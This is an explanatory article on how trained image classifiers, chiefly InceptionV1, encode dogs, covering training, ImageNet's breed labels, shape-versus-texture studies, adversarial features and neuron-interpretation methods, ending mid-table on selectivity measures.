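# How a trained image classifier encodes dogs, and why its weights are hard to read

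## What an image classifier is and where a dog could be in it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "fire engine". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long sequence of multiplications and additions. The constants in that sequence are called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights using many labelled photographs until the network labels most of them correctly. Programmers write this procedure and design the sequence of calculations, but they do not choose the weights. So a network can distinguish a Great Dane from a Doberman even though no line of its program describes ears or snouts and no single weight encodes the difference.

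Researchers looking for where this ability sits have mostly studied convolutional networks, the type that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. They have studied InceptionV1 most closely. A team led from Google won the 2014 ImageNet competition with this network, which they entered under the name GoogLeNet. Each step of its arithmetic is easy to follow, but it is much harder to see what the steps accomplish together.

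### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values (red, green and blue). InceptionV1 takes in 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its basic operation is convolution. The program lays a small grid of weights, called a filter, over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number under it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture.

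Here is a strip of a grey picture, dark on the left and bright on the right, with a 3×3 filter beside it:

```
picture                filter
1   1   1   8   8      -1   0   1
1   1   1   8   8      -1   0   1
2   1   1   8   9      -1   0   1
```

The filter fits on the strip in three places. At the far left, it adds the right-hand column of the patch (1 + 1 + 1), subtracts the left-hand column (1 + 1 + 2) and multiplies the middle column by zero, so the sum is −1. One step to the right the sum is 24 − 3 = 21, and one step further it is 25 − 3 = 22. The sum is large where the strip changes from dark to bright and close to zero where the strip is even. These nine weights therefore detect vertical edges, but only give a large positive sum when the left side is dark and the right side is bright. On a mirror image of the strip, the same edge gives −22 and −21.

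After the sum comes ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), a step that replaces any negative value with zero. The three sums above become 0, 21 and 22. Training also supplies each filter with a constant, the bias, which the program adds before this step. The whole computation is

activation = max(0, bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉)

where the x's are the nine numbers under the filter and the w's are its nine weights.

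A filter and its ReLU together make one neuron, and the neuron's output for a given picture is its activation. In a convolutional network, the word "neuron" covers all positions in the picture because the program uses the same weights at each one. For example, the same edge detector works in the top left corner and the bottom right. Some papers use the term "unit" or "channel" instead of "neuron".

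The next layer takes the first layer's activations as input instead of pixels. Its filters have depth, so a 3×3 filter over a layer of 64 neurons needs a weight for each neuron at each of the nine positions, 576 in all. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on understanding networks through their weights, gives the basic rule for interpreting a weight. When the earlier neuron is active, a positive weight excites the later neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. In this way, edges can combine into curves, and curves into circles or eyes.

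A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without ReLU and the pooling steps described next, one could multiply all the layers together to get a single template of pixel weights for each label, and read the network by looking at these templates. ReLU prevents this by making the effect of a weight depend on which neurons the picture activates.

Between some layers, pooling steps shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In InceptionV1, the grid goes from 112 by 112 positions after the first layer to 7 by 7 at the end, while the number of neurons per layer rises from 64 to 1,024. The program then averages each of the last 1,024 neurons over its 49 positions and uses the averages to compute one weighted sum per label, a raw score called the label's logit.

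To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, an operation called softmax. Suppose there were only three labels, with logits of 4 for "Siberian husky", 3 for "Eskimo dog" and 0 for "laptop". The powers are 54.6, 20.1 and 1, and the probabilities are about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. Adding the two breeds gives a probability of about 99 per cent that the image shows a dog, although the breed is uncertain and none of the three outputs stands for "dog".

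### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a conference tutorial, illustrates the process with a photograph of a sheepdog. At the outset the network gives "sheepdog" a probability of 10 per cent, the same as "sea snake", "alp" and "soup bowl". Some updates later the figure is 33 per cent, and in the end it is 95. Each update follows the rule

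θ ← θ − η · dL/dθ

Here θ stands for all the weights, η is a small step size, and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The derivative dL/dθ gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A classifier's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. In Fong's example, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.11 to 0.05.

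The derivative for each logit is its label's probability, with one subtracted if the label is correct. So at the start the update pushes the "sheepdog" logit up with strength 0.9 and the "sea snake" logit down with strength 0.1. Applying the chain rule of calculus backward through the layers then gives the derivative for every weight in the network.

The loss compares only the network's final probabilities with the label, so the training rule doesn't specify what any neuron should stand for. If a neuron halfway through the network comes to respond to floppy ears, it's because the weights that produce this response lowered the loss, and this can happen without anyone noticing.

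Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, which introduced InceptionV1, gave the middle of the network an extra training signal. They attached two small auxiliary classifiers to intermediate layers, added their losses to the main one at a weight of 0.3, and discarded both classifiers after training. The auxiliary classifiers' losses also used only the thousand labels. The same paper recommends training on random crops that cover 8 to 100 per cent of a picture's area, so a crop of a sheepdog photograph may show one ear and some grass and still be labelled "sheepdog".

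### A thousand labels, none of them "dog"

The labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web sorted into the categories of WordNet, a lexical database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The organisers of the yearly ImageNet competition picked 1,000 of these categories. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), no category on the list could be an ancestor of another. "Dog" is an ancestor of "beagle", so the list could not contain both. The organisers chose breeds, and in 2012 they replaced 90 of the existing categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. They used the label "dog" in a separate contest on locating objects, which had 200 broader categories.

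ImageNet has 118 classes for domestic dog breeds, labels 151 to 268 inclusive. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) and *L-WISE* (2024) both use this range when they merge the breeds into a single "dog" class. Russakovsky and colleagues put the number of breeds at 120. The total depends on whether one counts wild relatives, since ImageNet's official list, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, also has entries for the dingo and the African hunting dog, which fall outside that range.

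Dog breeds make up nearly 12 per cent of ImageNet's labels. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ask whether this share reflects human experience or the outlook of dog owners. The training set has 1,281,167 pictures, with between 732 and 1,300 per label, so a network trains on somewhere between 86,000 and 153,000 pictures labelled with a breed.

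The labels are not perfectly reliable. Online workers saw a candidate picture with a definition and confirmed or denied that the object was there, without being offered a similar breed as an alternative. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures and found five errors. Kisel and colleagues found a higher rate of problems when they compared several later re-labelling efforts on the validation set, the 50,000 pictures on which researchers usually measure accuracy. Even among the pictures on which every reviewer agreed, about 6 per cent had a wrong label, showed several labelled objects or were ambiguous. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate how fine the distinctions are with pictures of a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, which a casual viewer would struggle to tell apart.

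The classifier has no output for "dog", but a user can calculate a probability for it by adding up the probabilities of the 118 breeds. The network may also form something like a general concept of a dog as it identifies the breed. There is good reason to expect this, because a neuron that responds to dog-like heads helps separate all 118 breeds from most of the other 882 labels, so training on any breed can strengthen it. But the loss does not require it. A network with 118 separate breed detectors that shared nothing above the level of edges and textures would do equally well if its probabilities were as good. The only way to find out is to examine a trained network. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found many neurons devoted to parts of dogs, along with a dog-head detector whose wiring they traced through several layers.

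### InceptionV1 and its neurons

InceptionV1 is small for its time. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, reports that it has 7 million weights, compared with 60 million for AlexNet, the 2012 winner. A single copy, shown each validation picture once, leaves the correct label out of its five best guesses for 10.07 per cent of them. The competition entry averaged the predictions of seven copies over 144 crops of each picture, which reduced the error to 6.67 per cent.

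Distill, the online journal that published much of the work on this network, puts the number of neurons at around 10,000, which is best taken as a round figure. The main layer outputs in the original paper add up to about 5,800. Including the narrow intermediate layers that compress the data before the larger filters brings the total to about 7,300, and including the thousand logits brings it to about 8,300. By any of these counts, a group of people could study the neurons one at a time, which is why Distill's contributors chose InceptionV1.

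Most of the network consists of nine modules, named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. Within each module, filters of different sizes process the same input in parallel. A neuron's name gives its module and its number, so "4b:409" is neuron 409 of mixed4b. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* uses this neuron as its example of a probable dog-head detector. Mixed4b ends at the eleventh of the network's 22 layers. It has 512 neurons, and the network computes each one at every position on a 14 by 14 grid, so 4b:409 has 196 activations for any one picture, one for each place where a dog's head might be.

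### What it would mean to read the dog directly

Direct reading, in the strict sense, means working out from the network's stored numbers alone, without running it on pictures, that it recognises dogs and what it recognises them by. This excludes finding which photographs activate a neuron and computing an artificial picture that activates it, because both require running the network. The list of label names helps little. It shows that the network has an output for beagles, but not whether that output depends on the ears, the coat or the lawn in the background.

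The edge filter above passes the test because its nine weights apply to pixels, and everyone knows what a pixel is. The minus signs on the left and the plus signs on the right are enough to understand it. Deeper in the network, the weights apply to other neurons. In mixed4b, 64 neurons use 5×5 filters (4b:409 is among them if the numbering follows the order of the paper's table). Each has 600 weights on 24 intermediate neurons, and each intermediate neuron takes a weighted sum of all 512 outputs of mixed4a. Olah and colleagues usually multiply the two steps together, which ignores the ReLU between them. The result for one neuron is a block of 12,800 numbers. Someone who does not know what the 512 earlier neurons respond to can learn very little from it.

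Olah concludes that weights make sense only to someone who already understands the neurons they connect. The slides compare this to a computer program that lists variables such as "is_dog" and "is_wheel" but has question marks in place of their definitions. Olah therefore recommends understanding the neurons before the weights, and in 2020 the team estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well. But it identified them largely with the help of pictures. Weights interpreted with this help are good evidence about how a network works, but this is not strictly direct reading, so it doesn't establish that a network's knowledge can be read from its weights alone.

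### One neuron or many

How hard a network's weights are to read depends on how the network stores a concept. There are two old, competing views of this from the study of brains and minds. On the localist view, each concept has its own neuron. Neuroscientists call the extreme case the "grandmother cell", after a late-1960s joke about a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues championed the rival view, distributed representations, in the 1980s. On this view, a concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

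Ten neurons can stand for only ten concepts if each concept has its own neuron, but they have 1,024 different on-off patterns, each of which could stand for a concept. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so what the network learns about collies carries over to sheepdogs. But patterns can be ambiguous when several things appear together. For example, "dog" might be neurons 1 and 2, "cat" 3 and 4, "car" 1 and 3, and "boat" 2 and 4. A picture of a dog and a cat would then switch on all four neurons, and so would a picture of a car and a boat.

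In a network, the two views are ends of one scale. The activations of a layer at one position form a vector, or list of numbers, and the weights in any weighted combination of them define a direction in the space of such vectors. If "dog" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two neurons, then activations of 3 and 4 give a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A grandmother cell is a direction with a weight of 1 on one neuron and 0 on all the others. This is why Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction that represents a property of the picture, and treat the single neuron as a convenient special case.

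Real networks show a mixture. Neuron 4b:409 looks much like a dedicated cell for dog heads, though other neurons respond to them too. In experiments with Andrea Vedaldi, Fong found that the number of neurons needed to pick out a concept varied. Of "person" and "aeroplane", one needed 8 neurons and the other 64. A neuron in AlexNet responded about equally well to sheep, horses and cows, so it can still be loosely understood as a farm animal detector.

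Olah and colleagues found a neuron in the layer mixed4c that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. Someone who correctly identified those neurons as dog detectors would still miss that they also encode cars.

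## What in a picture makes the network answer dog

Researchers can learn a good deal about a classifier without examining its weights, by altering a picture and seeing whether the answer changes. To identify a dog in a photograph, the network could use the animal's outline, the texture of its coat, its colours, or the lawn or sofa behind it. When these occur together, researchers cannot tell from a correct answer which of them the network used.

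### Outline against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed silhouettes and line drawings of objects to people and to networks. The networks recognised far fewer of them than the people did. The networks may need texture, or they may cope badly with any image that looks unlike their training photographs. So the team made more natural-looking pictures in which outline and texture point to different answers.

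The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, cat and elephant, and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin. They then used style transfer, which repaints an object photograph with the fine local patterns of a texture picture but keeps the larger contours, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these, using only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither outline nor texture.

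Of the answers that matched either the outline or the texture, 95.9 per cent matched the outline for people and 31.2 per cent for InceptionV1. The figure was only 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network that appears in most of the later studies. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant.

Training can reverse this preference. The team repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by outline rather than texture 81 per cent of the time.

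### How far small patches go

If texture matters so much, a network might not need the whole animal to recognize a dog. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with a modified ResNet-50 called BagNet. It computes the evidence for each label separately in every small square patch of the picture, then averages over the patches. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so BagNet can't use the position of a dog's head relative to its body.

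With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 per cent of the picture's area, BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.6 per cent of the validation pictures. InceptionV1, which processes the whole picture at once, reaches 89.9 per cent. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet still reached 80.5 per cent, about the level of AlexNet.

Because each patch contributes separately to BagNet's answer, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most. For animals, these often showed eyes or legs. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed human fingers against a greenish background, since anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. Treating patches separately also means that five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

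This shows that local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks use only local evidence. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, another convolutional network, comes fairly close to doing so. When they scrambled the pictures to destroy the overall shape but keep the local patterns, its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. They also blanked out patches one at a time and together. In VGG-16, patches more than 30 pixels apart affected the result almost independently. In deeper and more accurate networks, such patches interacted more, so those networks make some use of how distant parts fit together.

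### Later tests of shape and texture

The test with conflicting outline and texture became standard, but it has several flaws. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the outline does. It also carries over colour and bits of contour. And the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards the outline. The objection about backgrounds has some experimental support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the outline score of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

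Many of the pictures are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose from all their labels instead of the 16 categories. On average, the networks named the outline's category for 4 per cent of the pictures, the texture's for 21 per cent, and neither for most of them.

Burgert and colleagues used 800 ordinary pictures from the same 16 categories, without conflicting evidence, and weakened one kind of evidence at a time. They disturbed shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the overall layout and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people did the same task. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures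 as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

| | Overall layout shuffled | Smaller parts shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

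A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention instead of convolution. CLIP is a method for training a network to match pictures with their captions.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. When they checked ImageNet's 1,000 labels one by one, the pattern held for 88 per cent of them. The exceptions they list include two dog breeds. The network relied unusually heavily on texture for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and unusually little on local shape for the Appenzeller, which they mistakenly describe as a cheese.

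But shuffling 36 squares may do more damage than smoothing. The squares are about 37 pixels wide, so either ResNet-50 uses arrangements larger than that or the false edges where the squares meet reduce its accuracy. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the comparison fair. They compared alterations that did equal damage, measured by how well a fixed set of simple picture statistics could still separate the 16 categories. They also warped the pictures smoothly instead of shuffling them. All five convolutional networks they tested, including a successor of InceptionV1, now lost more accuracy when blurring removed the texture than when warping disturbed the shape.

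This comparison reverses the order again, but it also has a weakness, because blurring softens contours as well as texture. In a typical setting, the brightness changes in a blurred picture had a correlation of only 0.57 with those in the original, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from shape.

Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, for categories in which one or the other is distinctive, such as clocks and strawberries. They scored networks by how high the correct label ranked among all labels. On this measure, ResNet-50 is about evenly balanced between shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict pictures.

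For older convolutional networks, the answer depends heavily on how researchers measure it, but the networks seem to use both texture and local shape. The evidence on newer networks is more consistent. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept when an image's smaller parts were shuffled, and CLIP's results are close to those of people. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally withstood both blurring and warping better than convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all the networks they tested from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families.

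### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks also respond to changes too faint for people to notice. An adversarial example is a picture altered in this way so that a network gives the wrong answer. To make one, an attacker runs the training procedure but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, in whatever direction lowers the loss for the wrong label.

Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as a kind of malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint alterations often contain real evidence. Let y be +1 if a picture shows a dog and −1 if it doesn't, and let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in picture x. The pattern is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst possible small change to each picture:

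average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Here δ is the change, which must stay below a fixed size. Suppose a furriness score averages 1 on dogs and −1 on other things, and a small change can shift it by 0.1. Furriness is robust, because its worst-case average is still 0.9. A faint pixel pattern that averages 0.2 on dogs and −0.2 elsewhere is also useful, but it is not robust if a small change can shift it by 0.5, because its worst-case average is then −0.3. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two, because both help lower the loss.

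To find out whether real photographs contain useful patterns of the second kind, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary network on photographs with correct labels.
2. They assigned each training picture a new label. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, which turns every dog into a "cat".
3. They adjusted the pixels to make the network give the new label, within a tight limit. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the permitted change is about 2 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.
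4. They stored the altered picture under its new label. To a person, it still shows a dog and the label looks like a mistake.
5. They trained a second network from scratch on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and a cut-down ImageNet with nine animal classes, one of which contains all 118 dog breeds. The table gives the percentage of genuine test photographs that each network classified correctly.

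| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Cut-down ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, next label on the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. On the animal pictures, always answering "dog" would score about 58 per cent, because 118 of the 203 original labels are dogs. The score of 64.4 per cent is only about six points higher, but the second network had no reason to favour "dog", because most of its training pictures were dogs labelled "cat".

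In the last row's training set, a dog's visible ears and fur go with the label "cat", so a network that had learned from them would call a real dog a cat. The second network still classified most of the real animal photographs correctly, so it must have learned largely from the invisible alterations. Those alterations were whatever changed the first network's answer, so part of what makes an ordinary network answer "dog" is probably invisible to people.

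Networks can classify pictures without much of this evidence. Ilyas and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 while attacking its training pictures, which makes fragile patterns useless to it. Its accuracy on normal pictures was 90.8 per cent, about four points lower than with ordinary training. On attacked pictures, it got 70.9 per cent right, while the ordinary network got none.

### Replies to the experiment

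In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of the replies published in Distill, Goh (2019) tested whether traces of visible evidence had slipped into the altered pictures. Goh trained a very simple classifier that could use only robust patterns. With the random labels, it reached 23.5 per cent on genuine CIFAR-10 pictures, so some evidence had leaked. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-rule result is therefore more reliable than the random-label result, even though its accuracy is lower.

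Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful evidence. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These alterations fooled their target 99.3 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7 per cent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the second network got 2.8 per cent of genuine pictures right, compared with 33.2 per cent for alterations made in the standard way. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted this result and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example was a feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and describes those without useful evidence as blind spots of one particular set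 of weights. Superposition may be another reason small changes can mislead a network.

Eric Wallace's reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second network might merely copy the first through the labels. The original team answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first's weights. It could still be learning the patterns that the first network uses, which is what the team had proposed.

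In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how real these patterns are. They built pictures that contained only the fragile patterns and trained networks on them by several methods. In one collection, training with labels gave 64.5 per cent of the accuracy that natural pictures gave. Training a diffusion model, which learns without labels by restoring noisy pictures, gave only 14.1 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They may be right, but a dog classifier is trained with labels, so it can still rely on these patterns.

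### The background

Backgrounds are easier to test because an experimenter can cut the animal out. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks tested on ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet, could often name the class from the background alone. The experimenters also pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from pictures of random classes. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so any difference in accuracy comes from what the background shows. Accuracy was lower with the random backgrounds, and in some of the errors the network named the background's class.

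This matters because the best-known example of the problem is artificial. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues presented a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. They had deliberately trained it on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't, to see whether people would notice the flaw. The networks in *Noise or Signal*, by contrast, learned to rely on backgrounds through ordinary training. Networks vary in how much they do this, however. In Brendel and Bethge's examples, BagNet largely ignored the forest behind a deer.

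### Why answers alone do not locate the evidence

Networks that work differently inside can give very similar answers. The logits of BagNet with 33-pixel patches correlate at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, even though only VGG-16 can combine distant parts of a picture. So we cannot tell from a network's answers to altered pictures whether it has a general dog detector.

A network may also encode information that does not determine its answer. Jiang and colleagues point to earlier studies suggesting that the middle layers can still represent an animal's shape when texture determines the label. Detecting this requires measuring neuron activations, because a test that records only the label would miss it.

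## What single neurons respond to

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the photographs that excite it most, compute an artificial picture that excites it even more, or compare the parts of a picture where it is active with the regions people have labelled. All three methods have identified neurons that seem to respond to dogs, but researchers disagree about how much this proves. Several teams have also tested whether the methods are reliable.

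### The photographs that excite a neuron most

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the neuron most. For neuron 4b:409 of InceptionV1, these photographs show dogs' heads. Olah points out that the neuron might respond only to snouts, which appear in photographs along with the rest of the head, or to a kind of fur that grows only on heads.

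In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) combined the photographs that most activate a neuron into one image. They cropped each of up to 100 photographs to the area that affects the neuron, then averaged the crops, giving more weight to those that activated it more strongly. In the fifth layer of VGG-M, another convolutional network, some of the averages look like a dog's face. Others are blurry because the crops have little in common.

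The top photographs also leave out weaker responses. A neuron could respond strongly to dogs' heads and half as strongly to teapots, and no teapot would appear among them. Olah and colleagues therefore looked at moderate activations as well when they studied neurons that detect curves. These mostly came from imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.

### Feature visualization

Feature visualization adjusts pixels in the same way as an adversarial attack, but the aim is to raise the activation of one neuron. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed searching for the picture

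x* = the x with the largest a(x), among all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on picture x. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so that the program cannot raise the activation just by scaling them up. The search starts from random noise and changes all the pixels, step by step, in the direction that raises the activation.

Without further constraints, this produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, sort the remedies into three families:

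- Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture at each step. This suppresses the noise but also weakens real edges.
- Shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- Search only among pictures that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. The results look realistic, but it is hard to tell which of the two networks a detail came from.

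Most of the pictures made for "Feature Visualization" took 2,560 steps. Before each step, the program shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also adjusted the strengths of coarse and fine waves instead of individual pixels, which reduced the noise further.

The synthetic image optimised to activate neuron 4b:409 combines a snout, eyes and fur, arranged like a head. Photographs cannot show whether the eyes matter to the neuron's response, because eyes and snouts appear together in them. The optimisation would add eyes only if they raised the activation or came along with something that did. Olah concludes that the neuron detects something close to a dog's head.

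Olah and colleagues use the same argument for a neuron that they believe detects dogs' heads in any pose. Its synthetic picture has impossible geometry, but the photographs that excite the neuron support their interpretation. They suggest testing such a neuron further with a 3D model of a dog's head turned to different angles. The connections into dog-head neurons provide separate evidence.

A single synthetic picture can still be misleading. The picture for neuron 143 of mixed4a has eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then computed several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves. They concluded that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

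The same technique showed that neuron 4e:55 responds to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they looked for a common feature but found none. Some of its synthetic pictures contain whiskers and eyes, and others contain shiny bodywork. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Because 4e:55 is polysemantic, a high activation does not reveal whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

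### Network Dissection

Both methods depend on someone looking at pictures and naming what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They used a collection called Broden, in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of many concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The procedure has four steps:

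1. Run the collection through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Choose a threshold that only the highest activations exceed. In the later version that Feucht and Bau describe, these are the top 1 per cent.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the picture and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare this area with the labelled area for each concept, and give the neuron the name of the concept that fits best.

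The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them. Here is a small example with a threshold of 5:

```
activation         above 5        labelled "dog"
0  1  2  1  0      . . . . .      . . . . .
1  6  8  3  0      . # # . .      . # # . .
0  7  9  2  1      . # # . .      . # # # #
1  6  3  1  0      . # . . .      . . # # #
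0  0  1  0  0      . . . . .      . . # . #
```

The neuron is above the threshold in 5 squares, and the dog covers 11. They share 4 squares, so the union has 5 + 11 − 4 = 12 squares and the IoU is 4/12, or 0.33. The neuron's active area matches the dog's head almost exactly, but its IoU for "dog" is low because the label covers the whole animal. In practice the counts cover the entire collection, so activity on pictures without dogs lowers the score further.

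Bau and colleagues found dog neurons in networks they had trained to recognise places, such as kitchens and forests, without any dog labels. The best one in InceptionV1, neuron 750 of module 4e, has an IoU of 0.203. Neurons in VGG-16 and ResNet-152 reach 0.205 and 0.216. A neuron counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04. If the two areas were equally large, an IoU of 0.2 would mean that about a third of each lay inside the other, and an IoU of 0.04 would mean about 8 per cent. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a neuron with an IoU of 0.09 as an airplane detector. It also reports that several neurons can match the same concept, so finding one dog neuron does not mean that the network encodes dogs only there.

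Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match concepts more often than mixtures of neurons do. They replaced a layer's neurons with increasingly random mixtures of them, and found that fewer and fewer of the mixtures matched a concept. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, the mixtures would have matched concepts as often as the neurons did. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also found that random directions often seem to have a meaning, but less often than neurons do.

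Further training can change what a neuron responds to. When Bau and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network to recognise scenes, a neuron that had matched "dog" came to match "waterfall". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports other such changes in AlexNet neurons after retraining from objects to scenes and from scenes to objects. A description of a neuron therefore applies only to one set of weights.

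### Do these neurons deserve to be called detectors?

A neuron that responds strongly to some dogs may not respond to most dogs, and may respond to many other things. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures of selectivity to the same set of about 5,200 neurons in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly.

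The measures disagreed sharply. Neuron 1199 of the layer fc6 seems at first to be an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies:

| Measure | How it is calculated | Neuron 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most exciting pictures that show a Monarch | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | Mean activation on Monarchs minus the mean on everything else, divided by the sum of the two means | 0.92 |
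| Maximum informedness | Share of Monarchs above the best threshold, plus share of other pictures below it, minus 1 | 0.82 |
| Hit rate of the top 60 | Share of all Monarchs that are among the 60 most exciting pictures | 0.05 |

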